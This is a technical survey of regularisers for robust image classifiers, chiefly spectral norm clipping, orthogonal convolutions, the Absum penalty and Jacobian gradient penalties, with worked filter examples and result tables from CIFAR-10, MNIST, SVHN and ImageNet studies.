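1. Pad every filter with zeros to the size of the image and take its Fourier transform, which gives one small matrix $P(u,v)$ of channel responses for each frequency.
2. Find the singular values and vectors of each small matrix.
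3. Replace every singular value above $c$ with $c$, and multiply the pieces back together.
4. Apply the inverse Fourier transform, which gives filters as large as the image.
5. Keep only the weights that fit in the original kernel, and discard the rest.

After the fourth step, the layer is the closest one to the original whose norm is within the limit, but the fifth step can push the norm back above it. For example, the filter with weights 1 and −1 on a row of four pixels has gains of 0, √2, 2 and √2. Clipping these gains at 1 produces a filter with four weights, 0.60, −0.60, −0.10 and 0.10. The fifth step keeps only the first two weights, which raises the highest gain to 1.21. A second round of the steps lowers it to 1.10, and further rounds bring it closer to 1.

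Sedghi and colleagues found that a single round often came close enough. Training changes the weights slowly, so each round starts from the result of the last. In their main experiment, they ran one round every 100 training steps.

For $m$ channels and an $N\times N$ image, finding the singular values takes on the order of $N^2m^2(m+\log N)$ operations, compared with $N^6m^3$ for the full matrix. With 64 channels and a 32 × 32 image, that is about a million times fewer. But the number of operations still grows with the size of the image, whereas for weight decay and L1 it depends only on the number of weights. Kanai and colleagues clipped the singular values once every 100 steps and could not run the constraint on images wider than 256 pixels, although their code was hard to run in parallel.

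Sedghi and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary images and did not test attacks. They used a 32-layer residual network (a network with skip connections) whose convolutions had norms between 2.5 and 2.8. Clipping these norms to 0.5 lowered the test error on CIFAR-10 from 6.2 to 5.3 per cent.

### Why reshaping the kernel measures a different norm

In 2017, Yoshida and Miyato proposed rearranging a layer's $k\times k\times m\times m$ weights into a matrix with $mk^2$ rows and $m$ columns. They penalised the largest singular value of this matrix instead of the layer's spectral norm, which is harder to compute.

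With one channel, the reshaped matrix is a single column of nine numbers. Its only singular value is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.33 for the averaging filter and 4.47 for the Laplacian. The true norms of these convolutions are 1 and 8.

The reshaped matrix describes the layer's response to one 3 × 3 window on its own. In an image, the windows overlap and each pixel contributes to nine of them, so their responses can reinforce one another. For a 3 × 3 kernel, the true norm can be anything from one to three times the reshaped norm. If each layer's norm were wrong by a factor of 3, the product over 20 layers would be wrong by a factor of 3.5 billion.

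Such errors matter a great deal for a guarantee, but they don't necessarily reduce accuracy. When Sedghi and colleagues clipped the reshaped matrix instead, their best accuracy was the same as with the exact method. The exact method was faster, taking 11,004 seconds for 10,000 batches compared with 14,490, probably because a graphics processor can handle its many small matrices at once.

### What batch normalisation undoes

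Sedghi and colleagues also clipped the operator norm of every convolution to 0.1, and the test error rose only to 6.7 per cent. Convolutions that each shrink the signal at least tenfold would together almost eliminate it, but skip connections and batch normalisation help to preserve it. Batch normalisation divides each channel by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a trained factor $\gamma$. If every weight in a filter becomes ten times smaller, so does the standard deviation, and the normalised output stays practically the same.

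*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) gives the Lipschitz constant of batch normalisation as the largest value of $|\gamma_i|/\sigma_i$ over all channels, where $\gamma_i$ is the channel's learned scale and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation. Its method therefore limits $\gamma$ as well as the convolution. In *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024) found that the norm of batch normalisation rose as they clipped the convolution before it. The two layers together could still have a norm much larger than 1 when the convolution was clipped to 1, so they clipped both layers as one linear map.

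Batch normalisation fully cancels a penalty only when the penalty shrinks the whole filter evenly. Clipping the Laplacian's gain at 4 halves it on the checkerboard but leaves it at 4 on the finest vertical stripes. Batch normalisation then rescales both gains by the same factor, so they stay equal. This may be why Sedghi and colleagues were surprised to find that clipping and batch normalisation each improved results even when the other was already in use. Weight decay can't reduce the sensitivity of a layer followed by batch normalisation just by making the filters smaller, so any benefit must come from how it changes training.

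*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks tended to diverge or fail to train when the norm of batch normalisation was scaled down to 1. The paper instead lets each layer learn a higher limit and penalises that limit.

Skip connections also loosen the bound. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) notes that a block with a skip connection can have a Lipschitz constant of 2 even if neither path's constant exceeds 1. Over the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50, the bound can then grow by a factor of 65,536. Halving the sum in each block keeps the block's constant at or below 1.

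### Parseval networks and cheaper bounds

An early attempt to control the whole network's constant was *Parseval Networks* (2017). Its regulariser pushes all of a layer's singular values towards 1, including the small ones:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$$

With a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty turns a singular value $s$ into $s(3-s^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69 after one step, 0.87 after two and 0.98 after three. A square matrix whose singular values are all 1 is orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every input.

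*Parseval Networks* reported accuracy close to the best of its time and notable gains on adversarial examples. Kanai and colleagues describe those gains as robustness to the fast gradient sign method, which is much weaker than PGD. *Parseval Networks* also gave no strict guarantee because, as Brau and colleagues explain, only a few of these steps are practical after each training update, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal. For convolutions, its method also worked on the reshaped kernel, with an extra factor to compensate for overlapping windows.

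Later researchers looked for ways to bound the true norm of a convolution with less computation. One method reshapes the kernel in four ways, takes the smallest of the four norms and multiplies it by the square root of the kernel's area. This gives exactly 1 for the averaging filter and 13.3 for the Laplacian, whose true norm is 8. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) derives a tighter bound from the norm of the kernel treated as a four-dimensional array. The amount of computation for either bound does not depend on the size of the image.

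A certificate needs a bound on each layer's spectral norm that is never too low. Power iteration, a popular method, starts with a random input, repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose, and measures how much the layer stretches the result. Its estimates approach the spectral norm from below. For a matrix with singular values 3 and 4, starting from an equal mixture, they are 3.54, 3.78 and 3.92. Stopping early therefore gives too small a constant and too large a certificate. Gram iteration multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, repeats this with the result, and takes the matching root of the Frobenius norm at each step. Its estimates approach the spectral norm from above, and for the same matrix they are 5, 4.28 and 4.05.

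Brau and colleagues describe an extreme example of invalid certificates. Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in the code of a method called GloRo to obtain a model with certificates for 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images against perturbations of L2 size up to 1.58. Attacks within that limit succeeded on an even larger share of the images.

### Convolutions that cannot amplify

A more recent approach builds layers whose norm cannot exceed 1, regardless of training. The product bound for the whole network is then also 1, and it can be fairly tight if the layers are orthogonal.

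An orthogonal convolution has a gain of 1 for every wave and every mixture of waves, so it is equally sensitive to all frequencies. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that a single-channel orthogonal filter with wrap-around padding and a stride of 1 must have exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. Filters with many channels have more freedom, because each frequency's channel matrix can be any orthogonal matrix, or its complex equivalent.

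The Cayley method (2021) constructs these matrices in the frequency domain. With one channel, it turns each frequency's response into a fraction such as $(1-ib)/(1+ib)$, which has magnitude 1 for any real number $b$. The resulting filters can be as wide as the image, so the network applies them by Fourier transform. BRONet (2025) uses reflections, which also preserve length. AOL (2022) requires less computation because it rescales the weights by an easily computed bound. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt has no convolutions and moves information across the image by shifting channels.

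These networks also need a training loss that rewards large margins. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-56 with a network of Lipschitz constant 1 around one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin was 10.2, but it fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. The other network's label was guaranteed not to change within a distance of about 0.24.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given size. The table gives Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for L2 sizes of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. "Generated" means that training included extra images generated by a diffusion model.

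| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, generated | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 94 per cent clean accuracy on this dataset, so the loss in clean accuracy has shrunk from about 20 points to about 2. Much of the improvement comes from extra data and larger networks, since the last LipNeXt has 512 million parameters and BRONet has 68 million. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy but the best certified accuracy, at 0.42, among networks trained without generated images.

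On ImageNet, Lipschitz-constrained networks still have much lower clean accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-50, which reaches about 76 per cent. A LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0 per cent clean accuracy and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14, while BRONet with generated images reached 52.3 and 40.7 per cent.

The certificates also cover only small perturbations. A single wave that peaks at 10/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, nearly four times the largest size in the table. On an ImageNet photograph its norm is about 10.8, more than 70 times the certified 0.14. The guarantees therefore do not cover the Single Fourier Attack at its usual strength, although a network may withstand much larger perturbations than those certified.

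Training speed is becoming less of an obstacle to using orthogonal convolutions. The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) offers versions that support strides and make training about 10 per cent slower. It lists half a dozen competing constructions and notes that the field has not settled on one.

### Does weight decay favour low frequencies?

The norms above limit the size of a layer's response, but a regulariser might also change which frequencies the network uses. *Frequency Regularization* (Lu, 2025) compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with strong weight decay and without any. During training, the squared strength of the filters at high frequencies grew to 5.5 times its starting value without weight decay and to 2.4 times with it. Lu describes this as 3.2 times less growth and concludes that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. Weight decay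 also raised test accuracy from 92.03 to 94.46 per cent.

The measurement does not establish that conclusion, because weight decay shrinks all weights and Lu's measure compares high-frequency strength only with its own starting value. If weight decay reduced every frequency equally, the measure would give the same result, and batch normalisation would cancel the reduction. Comparing high-frequency with low-frequency strength in the same filters would test the claim.

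The Fourier transform of a 3 × 3 grid also has few frequencies. Its fastest waves repeat every three pixels, so it doesn't include the finest stripes or the checkerboard. The Laplacian's highest gain at these frequencies is 6, but its true maximum is 8.

Lu's second experiment trained a small fully connected network to fit the sum of a slow, a medium and a fast sine wave. Moderate weight decay reduced how well the network captured the slow wave by 3 per cent, the medium one by 43 per cent and the fast one by 34 per cent. This fits a preference for slow waves, although the medium wave was affected more than the fast one. "Frequency" here means how quickly the correct output changes with the input, not how finely a pattern repeats across an image.

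The ResNet-18 trained with weight decay did more than six percentage points better on low-resolution images, as one would expect if it relied less on fine detail. However, its accuracy fell faster under random noise. Most of the energy in such noise lies at medium and high frequencies, so a network that filtered those out should have lost less accuracy. Lu suggests that the network had become too specialised in clean, smooth images.

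Lu did not test adversarial attacks, but Kanai and colleagues did, using the same architecture and dataset with weaker weight decay. The PGD perturbations against their network were still concentrated at high frequencies. With the spectral norm constraint, the perturbations shifted to low frequencies.

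## What does Absum do, and does it protect against single waves?

Kanai and colleagues designed Absum to reduce a network's sensitivity to waves while leaving it enough freedom to fit its training data. They intended it to run much faster than the spectral norm constraint (SNC) and to need about as much computation as weight decay.

### From L1 to Absum

Their argument starts from the worst case behind L1, in which each input is 1 under a positive weight and −1 under a negative one. But most convolutions in a network take their input from a ReLU, which never outputs a negative number, so this worst case cannot occur. Kanai and colleagues concluded that L1 overestimates the danger. They replaced the worst-case input with one in which every value is 1. The output is then the plain sum of the weights, and Absum penalises its absolute value:

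$$L+\lambda\sum_i\Big|\sum_{p,q}K^{(i)}_{p,q}\Big|$$

The outer sum runs over every pair of input and output channels, because each pair has its own small grid of weights. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 4,096 of these grids, and Absum treats each one as a separate filter.

For a kernel with only two weights, limiting the L1 penalty $|k_1|+|k_2|$ confines the weights to a diamond around zero. Applying the same limit to the Absum penalty $|k_1+k_2|$ confines them to a diagonal strip that contains the diamond and extends infinitely in both directions. Weights of 5 and −5, for example, have a penalty of 10 under L1, 50 under weight decay and zero under Absum.

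Absum differs most from L1 and weight decay when regularisation is strong enough to drive the penalty to zero. L1 and weight decay then force every weight in a filter to zero. Absum only requires the weights to sum to zero, so a 3 × 3 filter can still vary in eight of its nine dimensions. A 1 × 1 filter has a single weight, so Absum and L1 are the same penalty there. ResNet-18 has such filters in three of its skip connections.

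### The update

The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1, so ordinary gradient steps tend to jump back and forth across zero without settling there. Kanai and colleagues therefore split each training step in two. The first part is an ordinary gradient step on the loss. The second, called a proximal step, looks for new weights that are close to the current ones but have a smaller sum. For a filter with $n$ weights $k_j$ that add up to $s$, learning rate $\eta$ and penalty weight $\lambda$, the solution is

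$$k_j\leftarrow\begin{cases}k_j-\eta\lambda & \text{if } s>n\eta\lambda\\ k_j-s/n & \text{if } |s|\le n\eta\lambda\\ k_j+\eta\lambda & \text{if } s<-n\eta\lambda\end{cases}$$

For a 3 × 3 filter with $\eta\lambda=0.01$, the threshold $n\eta\lambda$ is 0.09. If the weights add up to 0.9, each one falls by 0.01 and the sum falls to 0.81. If they add up to 0.05, each one falls by about 0.0056 and the sum becomes exactly zero. In both cases all nine weights move by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same.

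Kanai and colleagues used the same value, 0.01, at the start of their main CIFAR-10 run, where the learning rate $\eta$ and the penalty weight $\lambda$ were both 0.1. At that strength, Absum comes close to fixing every sum at zero. A plain gradient step changes a filter's sum by $\eta$ times the total of its nine slopes, and the proximal step can cancel a change of up to $9\eta\lambda$. Ignoring momentum, a sum that has reached zero stays there unless the slopes add up to more than $9\lambda$, or 0.9.

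With L1 and weight decay, accuracy dropped sharply once the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeded 0.1, because the network could no longer fit the training data. With Absum, accuracy did not drop and the training loss still fell. A larger $\lambda$ has almost nothing left to penalise when all the sums are already zero, which helps to explain the difference.

### Does the argument hold?

Setting both frequencies to zero in the gain formula gives the absolute value of the sum of the weights. Absum therefore directly penalises only a filter's gain on a flat grey image. Because a 3 × 3 filter's gain changes gradually with frequency, its gains at the lowest frequencies also have to be small, but Absum does not limit its gain at high frequencies.

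Of the two example filters, Absum penalises only the averaging filter, which never amplifies anything. Its weights add up to 1, so its penalty is 1, and proximal steps of 0.01 would reduce the filter to zero in 12 steps. The Laplacian's weights add up to zero, so its penalty is zero and the proximal step never changes it, although its gain on the checkerboard is 8.

An input of all 1s is not the worst case for a non-negative input either. Let $P$ be the sum of a filter's positive weights and $N$ the sum of the sizes of its negative ones. If inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is largest when the input is 1 under all the weights of one sign and 0 under the rest. Its size is then the larger of $P$ and $N$:

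$$\max(P,N)=\tfrac12\big[(P+N)+|P-N|\big]$$

The true worst case is the average of the L1 penalty, $P+N$, and the Absum penalty, $|P-N|$. For the Laplacian, these penalties are 8 and 0, so the worst case is 4. Ruling out negative inputs can therefore at most halve the L1 figure, which doesn't justify replacing it with a figure that can be zero.

That halving applies only to the size of the output, not to its sensitivity, because a perturbation can lower an input even when the values before and after it are both non-negative. If the centre pixel goes from 0 to 1 while its four neighbours go from 1 to 0, the Laplacian's output goes from −4 to 4, a change of 8, which equals the L1 figure.

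The argument also doesn't cover the first layer, whose input is the image rather than the output of a ReLU. Kanai and colleagues rescaled the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images to have an average of zero, so many of the first layer's inputs were negative.

### Why a zero sum might still help

Research on training stability suggests a different reason why Absum could work, but this is an inference that Kanai and colleagues neither proposed nor tested.

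When a wave passes through a ReLU, the output contains a positive constant that raises the average of the whole hidden channel. The next filter multiplies this constant by the sum of its weights, so the shift disappears if the weights sum to zero. Batch normalisation would not remove the shift, because the amount it subtracts is fixed after training.

Ruff, Beck and Bach (2019), in *Mean Shift Rejection*, used the same property to train networks without batch normalisation. They compared it to an electronic amplifier that subtracts one input from another and so ignores noise that both share. The weights in each filter start with a sum of zero, and at each training step they subtracted most of the filter's average gradient to keep the sum near zero. A 110-layer residual network trained this way classified CIFAR-10 more accurately than one with batch normalisation. Their goal was stable training,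 and they did not study attacks.

Brock, De and Smith traced how such shifts build up in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets* (2021). When the inputs to a ReLU follow a standard normal distribution, its outputs have a mean of 0.40. Any set of weights whose mean is not zero passes on some of this shift, and in a deep network without normalisation the squared mean of a channel eventually exceeds its variance. They stopped this growth by subtracting the mean weight of each output channel from all the weights that feed it. This is a looser condition than Absum's, since a channel's weights can sum to zero overall even when those in its individual filters do not.

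Ordinary training does not keep weight sums near zero. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, found that the first training steps of a ReLU network push weights below zero in every layer but the first, even on random data, and that this shift persists. The shift matters less in a network like ResNet-18, where batch normalisation disrupts it.

The mean-shift explanation is also incomplete. A zero-sum filter removes the mean but may amplify the wave. For example, a ReLU turns a checkerboard of 1s and −1s into 1s and 0s, with a mean of 0.5. The Laplacian, a zero-sum filter, removes that mean but outputs 4s and −4s, which the next ReLU turns into 4s and 0s, with a mean of 2. After the last ReLU, no convolution remains to remove the shift before pooling. Zero padding also stops the weights from cancelling at the edge of the grid, and in the last layers of a ResNet-18 for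 32 × 32 images, 12 of the 16 positions are at the edge.

### Accuracy under single waves

Kanai and colleagues compared Absum with weight decay, L1, SNC and no regulariser on five datasets. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained a small network with two convolutional layers of 5 × 5 filters and two fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, they trained a ResNet-18 for 350 passes through the data. They applied each regulariser only to the convolutional filters.

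They then ran the Single Fourier Attack of Tsuzuku and Sato at every frequency, 784 for the smaller images and 1,024 for the larger ones. The waves peaked at 80/255 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, almost a third of the full brightness range, and at 10/255 on the other three datasets. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent, first under the wave that lowered it most and then on clean images.

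| Dataset | No regulariser | Weight decay | L1 | Absum | SNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.5 / 99.2 | 86.8 / 99.1 | 78.0 / 99.2 | 94.8 / 99.1 | 91.8 / 99.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 42.9 / 89.4 | 47.6 / 87.0 | 58.4 / 87.1 | 60.1 / 88.5 | 55.4 / 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.7 / 93.5 | 11.4 / 94.7 | 15.6 / 93.4 | 53.9 / 89.7 | 74.0 / 88.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.9 / 71.9 | 5.2 / 67.1 | 9.8 / 71.7 | 16.3 / 68.7 | 45.1 / 62.8 |
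| SVHN | 58.5 / 96.2 | 60.4 / 96.4 | 57.5 / 96.2 | 73.7 / 95.9 | 62.9 / 95.4 |

On CIFAR-10, an unregularised network was barely more accurate under the worst wave than guessing among ten classes. Weight decay made no difference to this accuracy, and L1 made very little. Absum raised accuracy under the worst wave by 42 percentage points but lowered clean accuracy by about 4. SNC's accuracy under the worst wave was 20 points higher than Absum's, and its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

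SNC also had a large lead on CIFAR-100, but lowered clean accuracy there by 9 points. Absum came first on the other three datasets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, SNC worked best at a limit of 10, the loosest of the five Kanai and colleagues tried. They explain that tighter limits made the gradients vanish in these networks, which have no skip connections.

The averages over all frequencies differ much less. On MNIST, every method averaged between 98.4 and 98.7 per cent, so the regularisers mattered only at a few frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 66.6 per cent without a regulariser, 79.1 with Absum and 85.6 with SNC.

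The CIFAR-10 networks trained with weight decay and L1 were especially sensitive to the wave with frequency indices (17, 17). On a 32-pixel grid, this is equivalent to 15 cycles in each direction, which is almost the finest possible checkerboard. The Laplacian's gain at this frequency is 7.9, and Absum does not limit such gains. Yet the Absum network scored at least 53.9 per cent at every frequency. Its protection must therefore come from something other than the gain that the penalty measures. The removal of mean shifts could explain this, but so could other indirect effects on training.

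The first layer may cause part of the loss in clean accuracy. A first-layer filter that sums to zero in each colour channel gives the same output on a flat blue area as on a flat green one, so it responds to colour only where the colour changes. Ruff and colleagues did not apply their zero-sum condition to the first layer, and their networks lost no accuracy.

### How far to trust the comparison

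Kanai and colleagues tried nine penalty weights for Absum, L1 and weight decay, and five limits for SNC. For each method, they reported the setting with the highest average accuracy under the Single Fourier Attack. They describe no separate validation images, and they used the same attack to choose each setting and to measure its success. All the methods had this advantage, but it somewhat inflates the absolute figures.

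The gaps between methods also depended on the criterion used to choose the settings. An appendix reports results with the settings chosen again, this time by accuracy under the worst wave. Weight decay then reached 94.7 per cent on MNIST, almost level with Absum's 95.3, and 70.8 on SVHN against Absum's 74.8. The large leads in the table for these two datasets therefore come mostly from how the settings were chosen. Absum kept a large lead on CIFAR-10, where weight decay rose to 20.8 per cent and L1 to 29.8, against Absum's 53.9.

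Each result comes from a single training run, and runs with different random starting weights would give somewhat different figures. The L1 results give a rough idea of how different. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the selected L1 penalty was the weakest on the list, $10^{-7}$, which should have had very little effect, and those networks scored within about one point of the unregularised ones under the worst wave. Two pairs of runs are limited evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain Absum's 42 points on CIFAR-10, though it could more easily explain the 1.7 points between Absum and L1 on Fashion-MNIST.

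With some settings, the network trained on SVHN learned to label every image "1". About a fifth of the images have that label, so such a network scores about 20 per cent under any attack, sometimes more than a properly trained one. Kanai and colleagues therefore left these results out.

### Removing high or low frequencies

If a regulariser makes a network depend less on fine detail, the network should do better when that detail is missing. Kanai and colleagues tested this with a low-pass filter, following Wang and colleagues, and then with a high-pass filter, which keeps only the fine detail. Both filters split the spectrum at a radius of half the image width from zero frequency. The networks were the same as in the previous table. The figures are percentage accuracies, first on low-pass and then on high-pass images.

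| Dataset | No regulariser | Weight decay | L1 | Absum | SNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0 / 27.3 | 99.0 / 40.1 | 99.1 / 47.0 | 99.0 / 13.2 | 99.0 / 33.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 / 10.0 | 83.9 / 10.1 | 82.6 / 10.0 | 84.2 / 29.8 | 84.3 / 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.5 / 28.2 | 52.8 / 19.9 | 47.0 / 20.4 | 64.5 / 28.8 | 82.1 / 12.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.8 / 2.7 | 36.2 / 2.2 | 31.5 / 1.8 | 41.4 / 4.0 | 61.2 / 1.1 |
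| SVHN | 11.1 / 6.4 | 28.1 / 19.6 | 17.0 / 7.5 | 53.0 / 15.5 | 18.8 / 6.1 |

Absum clearly beat weight decay and L1 on low-pass images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but SNC scored far higher on the two CIFAR datasets. The 5-point gain from weight decay on CIFAR-10 is close to the gain Lu found on low-resolution images.

The accuracy levels are hard to believe. On a 32-pixel image, a cut-off of 16 cycles removes only about a fifth of the frequencies, all fine diagonal patterns, yet the unregularised networks lost 46 points on CIFAR-10 and 85 on SVHN. With much stricter cut-offs, Krishnamachari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost only 17 points and Jo and Bengio's SVHN network lost 6. Kanai and colleagues may have used a different filter from the one they describe. The ranking of the methods on these images is probably more reliable than the size of the drops.

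Kanai and colleagues conclude from the two tests that SNC biases a network towards low frequencies and Absum does not bias it towards any band. The CIFAR-10 results fit this well. Compared with no regulariser, Absum raised low-pass accuracy by 17 points and left high-pass accuracy unchanged, while SNC raised low-pass accuracy by 35 points and more than halved high-pass accuracy. The PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 also fit, since those for the Absum network were not concentrated in any one frequency band.

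The other datasets give less support. Absum was the only method to score above chance on high-pass Fashion-MNIST images, but on MNIST it had the lowest score, less than half that of the unregularised network. On SVHN, every high-pass score was below the roughly 20 per cent that a network would get by always answering "1". The high-pass test may also favour Absum simply because high-pass filtering removes an image's average brightness, which a zero-sum filter ignores anyway.

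A bias towards low frequencies could have drawbacks that these tests don't measure. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, found on four datasets that such a bias made classifiers more robust to high-frequency corruption but less robust to low-frequency corruption. Kanai and colleagues did not test corruptions such as fog, so it is unknown whether SNC's lead would extend to those.

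### Speed and later work

Absum needs only one sum and one subtraction per weight. With a ResNet-18 and 32 × 32 images, a pass through the training data took about a tenth as long with Absum as with SNC. On random images up to 1,024 pixels wide, training time grew with image size about as fast with Absum as with weight decay or L1. For the small MNIST networks, SNC took about as long as the other methods.

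Absum's tenfold speed advantage depends heavily on how SNC was coded. If the clipping, done once every 100 steps, accounts for all the extra time, each round took about as long as 900 ordinary training steps. Kanai and colleagues ran these calculations in NumPy, a general-purpose library, and code written for a graphics processor would reduce the gap. Absum would still be faster, but on CIFAR-10 its accuracy under the worst wave is 20 points lower than SNC's.

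Kanai and colleagues published Absum at the AAAI conference in April 2020. No independent group seems to have replicated the results, and the original experiments used images no larger than 32 × 32 pixels, apart from random ones in the speed test. No one has tested whether Absum would protect an ImageNet network from the stripes that changed a third to a half of its predictions.

A later regulariser, from *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization* (Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2023), penalises almost the opposite property. It penalises the high-frequency part of each filter in the early layers and leaves the constant part alone. The penalty is zero for the averaging filter and positive for the Laplacian, the reverse of Absum's. Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues too report that their networks became more robust.

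## Can training steer a network towards chosen frequencies?

Absum and the norm penalties act on the weights of individual layers. Another family of regularisers acts on the input gradient, which describes how the whole network responds to a small change in the image. Let $g$ be the input gradient and $G$ its Fourier transform, scaled to preserve lengths. Then

$$\|g\|_2^2=\sum_{u,v}|G(u,v)|^2$$

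Training can reduce this total, which makes the network less sensitive to small changes of every kind. It can also move power between the terms of the sum. That changes which waves affect the network most, but may not reduce the total.

### Shrinking the whole gradient

Penalties on the gradient's size are older than research on adversarial examples. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), Drucker and Le Cun added a loss term that grows when small changes in the input change the output. They wanted networks to recognise new characters more accurately. They called the method double backpropagation and developed it in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992).

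The name refers to an extra backward pass. An ordinary training step runs the network forwards to get the loss, then backwards to get the slope of the loss for every weight. This penalty is itself made of slopes, so it needs one backward pass to find the slopes for the pixels and a second to find how those slopes depend on the weights. Drucker and Le Cun had to work out the formulas by hand, as *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) notes, whereas modern software derives them automatically. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) restated the penalty for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and used it as a defence against attacks.

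Many later versions penalise the Jacobian $J(x)$, a matrix of the slopes of the class scores, with one row per class and one column per pixel value. For cross-entropy, the input gradient of the loss is $g=J^\top(p-y)$, where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 99.9 per cent, $p-y$ is almost zero, so the input gradient can be tiny even when the scores change steeply. A penalty on the Jacobian remains large in that case.

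Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, train on

$$L+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\|J(x)\|_F^2$$

where $B$ is a batch of training images. Computing the Jacobian exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. They instead choose a random direction $v$ of length 1 among the $C$ class scores and use $C\,\|v^\top J\|_2^2$, which has the correct average. Suppose there are two classes, and the squared slopes add up to 9 for the first score and 1 for the second. A direction along the first score gives 2 × 9 = 18, one along the second gives 2, and the average over all directions is 10, the true total. The errors largely cancel over a batch of 100 images, so one direction per image produced almost the same networks as the exact method. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small MNIST network, and about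 twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) estimates the slope of the loss by finding the gradient's direction, moving the image a short distance that way, and measuring how much the loss changes. This avoids differentiating a gradient.

On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues' penalty reduced the norm of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy stayed at about 99 per cent. Weight decay reduced the norm to 4.6. Shrinking all the class scores would also lower the norm without making the network more robust, but cross-entropy counteracts this by favouring large gaps between scores. Hoffman and colleagues found large gains in robustness to random and adversarial perturbations, so the penalty did more than rescale the scores. Batch normalisation cancels the effect of weight decay but not of this penalty, because the Jacobian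 already includes every layer's rescaling.

### Tests of the gradient penalty

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) applied the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training. It reports high robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool (which looks for the nearest class boundary) and JSMA (which changes a few influential pixels). Combining the penalty with adversarial training improved robustness further.

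The penalty also limits universal perturbations. If the same small $\delta$ is added to $n$ images, the scores for image $x_i$ change by about $J(x_i)\delta$, so

$$\frac1n\sum_i\|J(x_i)\delta\|_2^2\;\le\;\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\|J(x_i)\|_F^2\Big)\|\delta\|_2^2$$

Training penalises the quantity in the bracket on the right. In *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), Co and others from the Gabor noise experiments derived bounds based on such norms. They trained LeNet networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and computed the perturbations on the defended networks. The penalty made the networks up to four times as robust while maintaining their accuracy on clean images. However, both datasets consist of small greyscale images, and single waves had barely affected three of Tsuzuku and Sato's four MNIST networks even without a defence. A follow-up, *Jacobian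 ensembles improve robustness trade-offs to adversarial attacks*, combined the penalty with ensembles, which are groups of networks whose outputs are combined.

Stronger evidence comes from ImageNet. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) penalised the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss, which determines how much a small L-infinity perturbation can raise it. The paper tested robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks, at 4/255. A vision transformer trained with the penalty correctly classified 51.6 per cent of images under attack and 77.8 per cent of clean images. Adversarial training gave 56.1 and 77.2 per cent, and ordinary training gave 0 and 84.2 per cent. Training with the penalty took about 63 per cent as long as adversarial training, but two and a half times as long as ordinary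 training.

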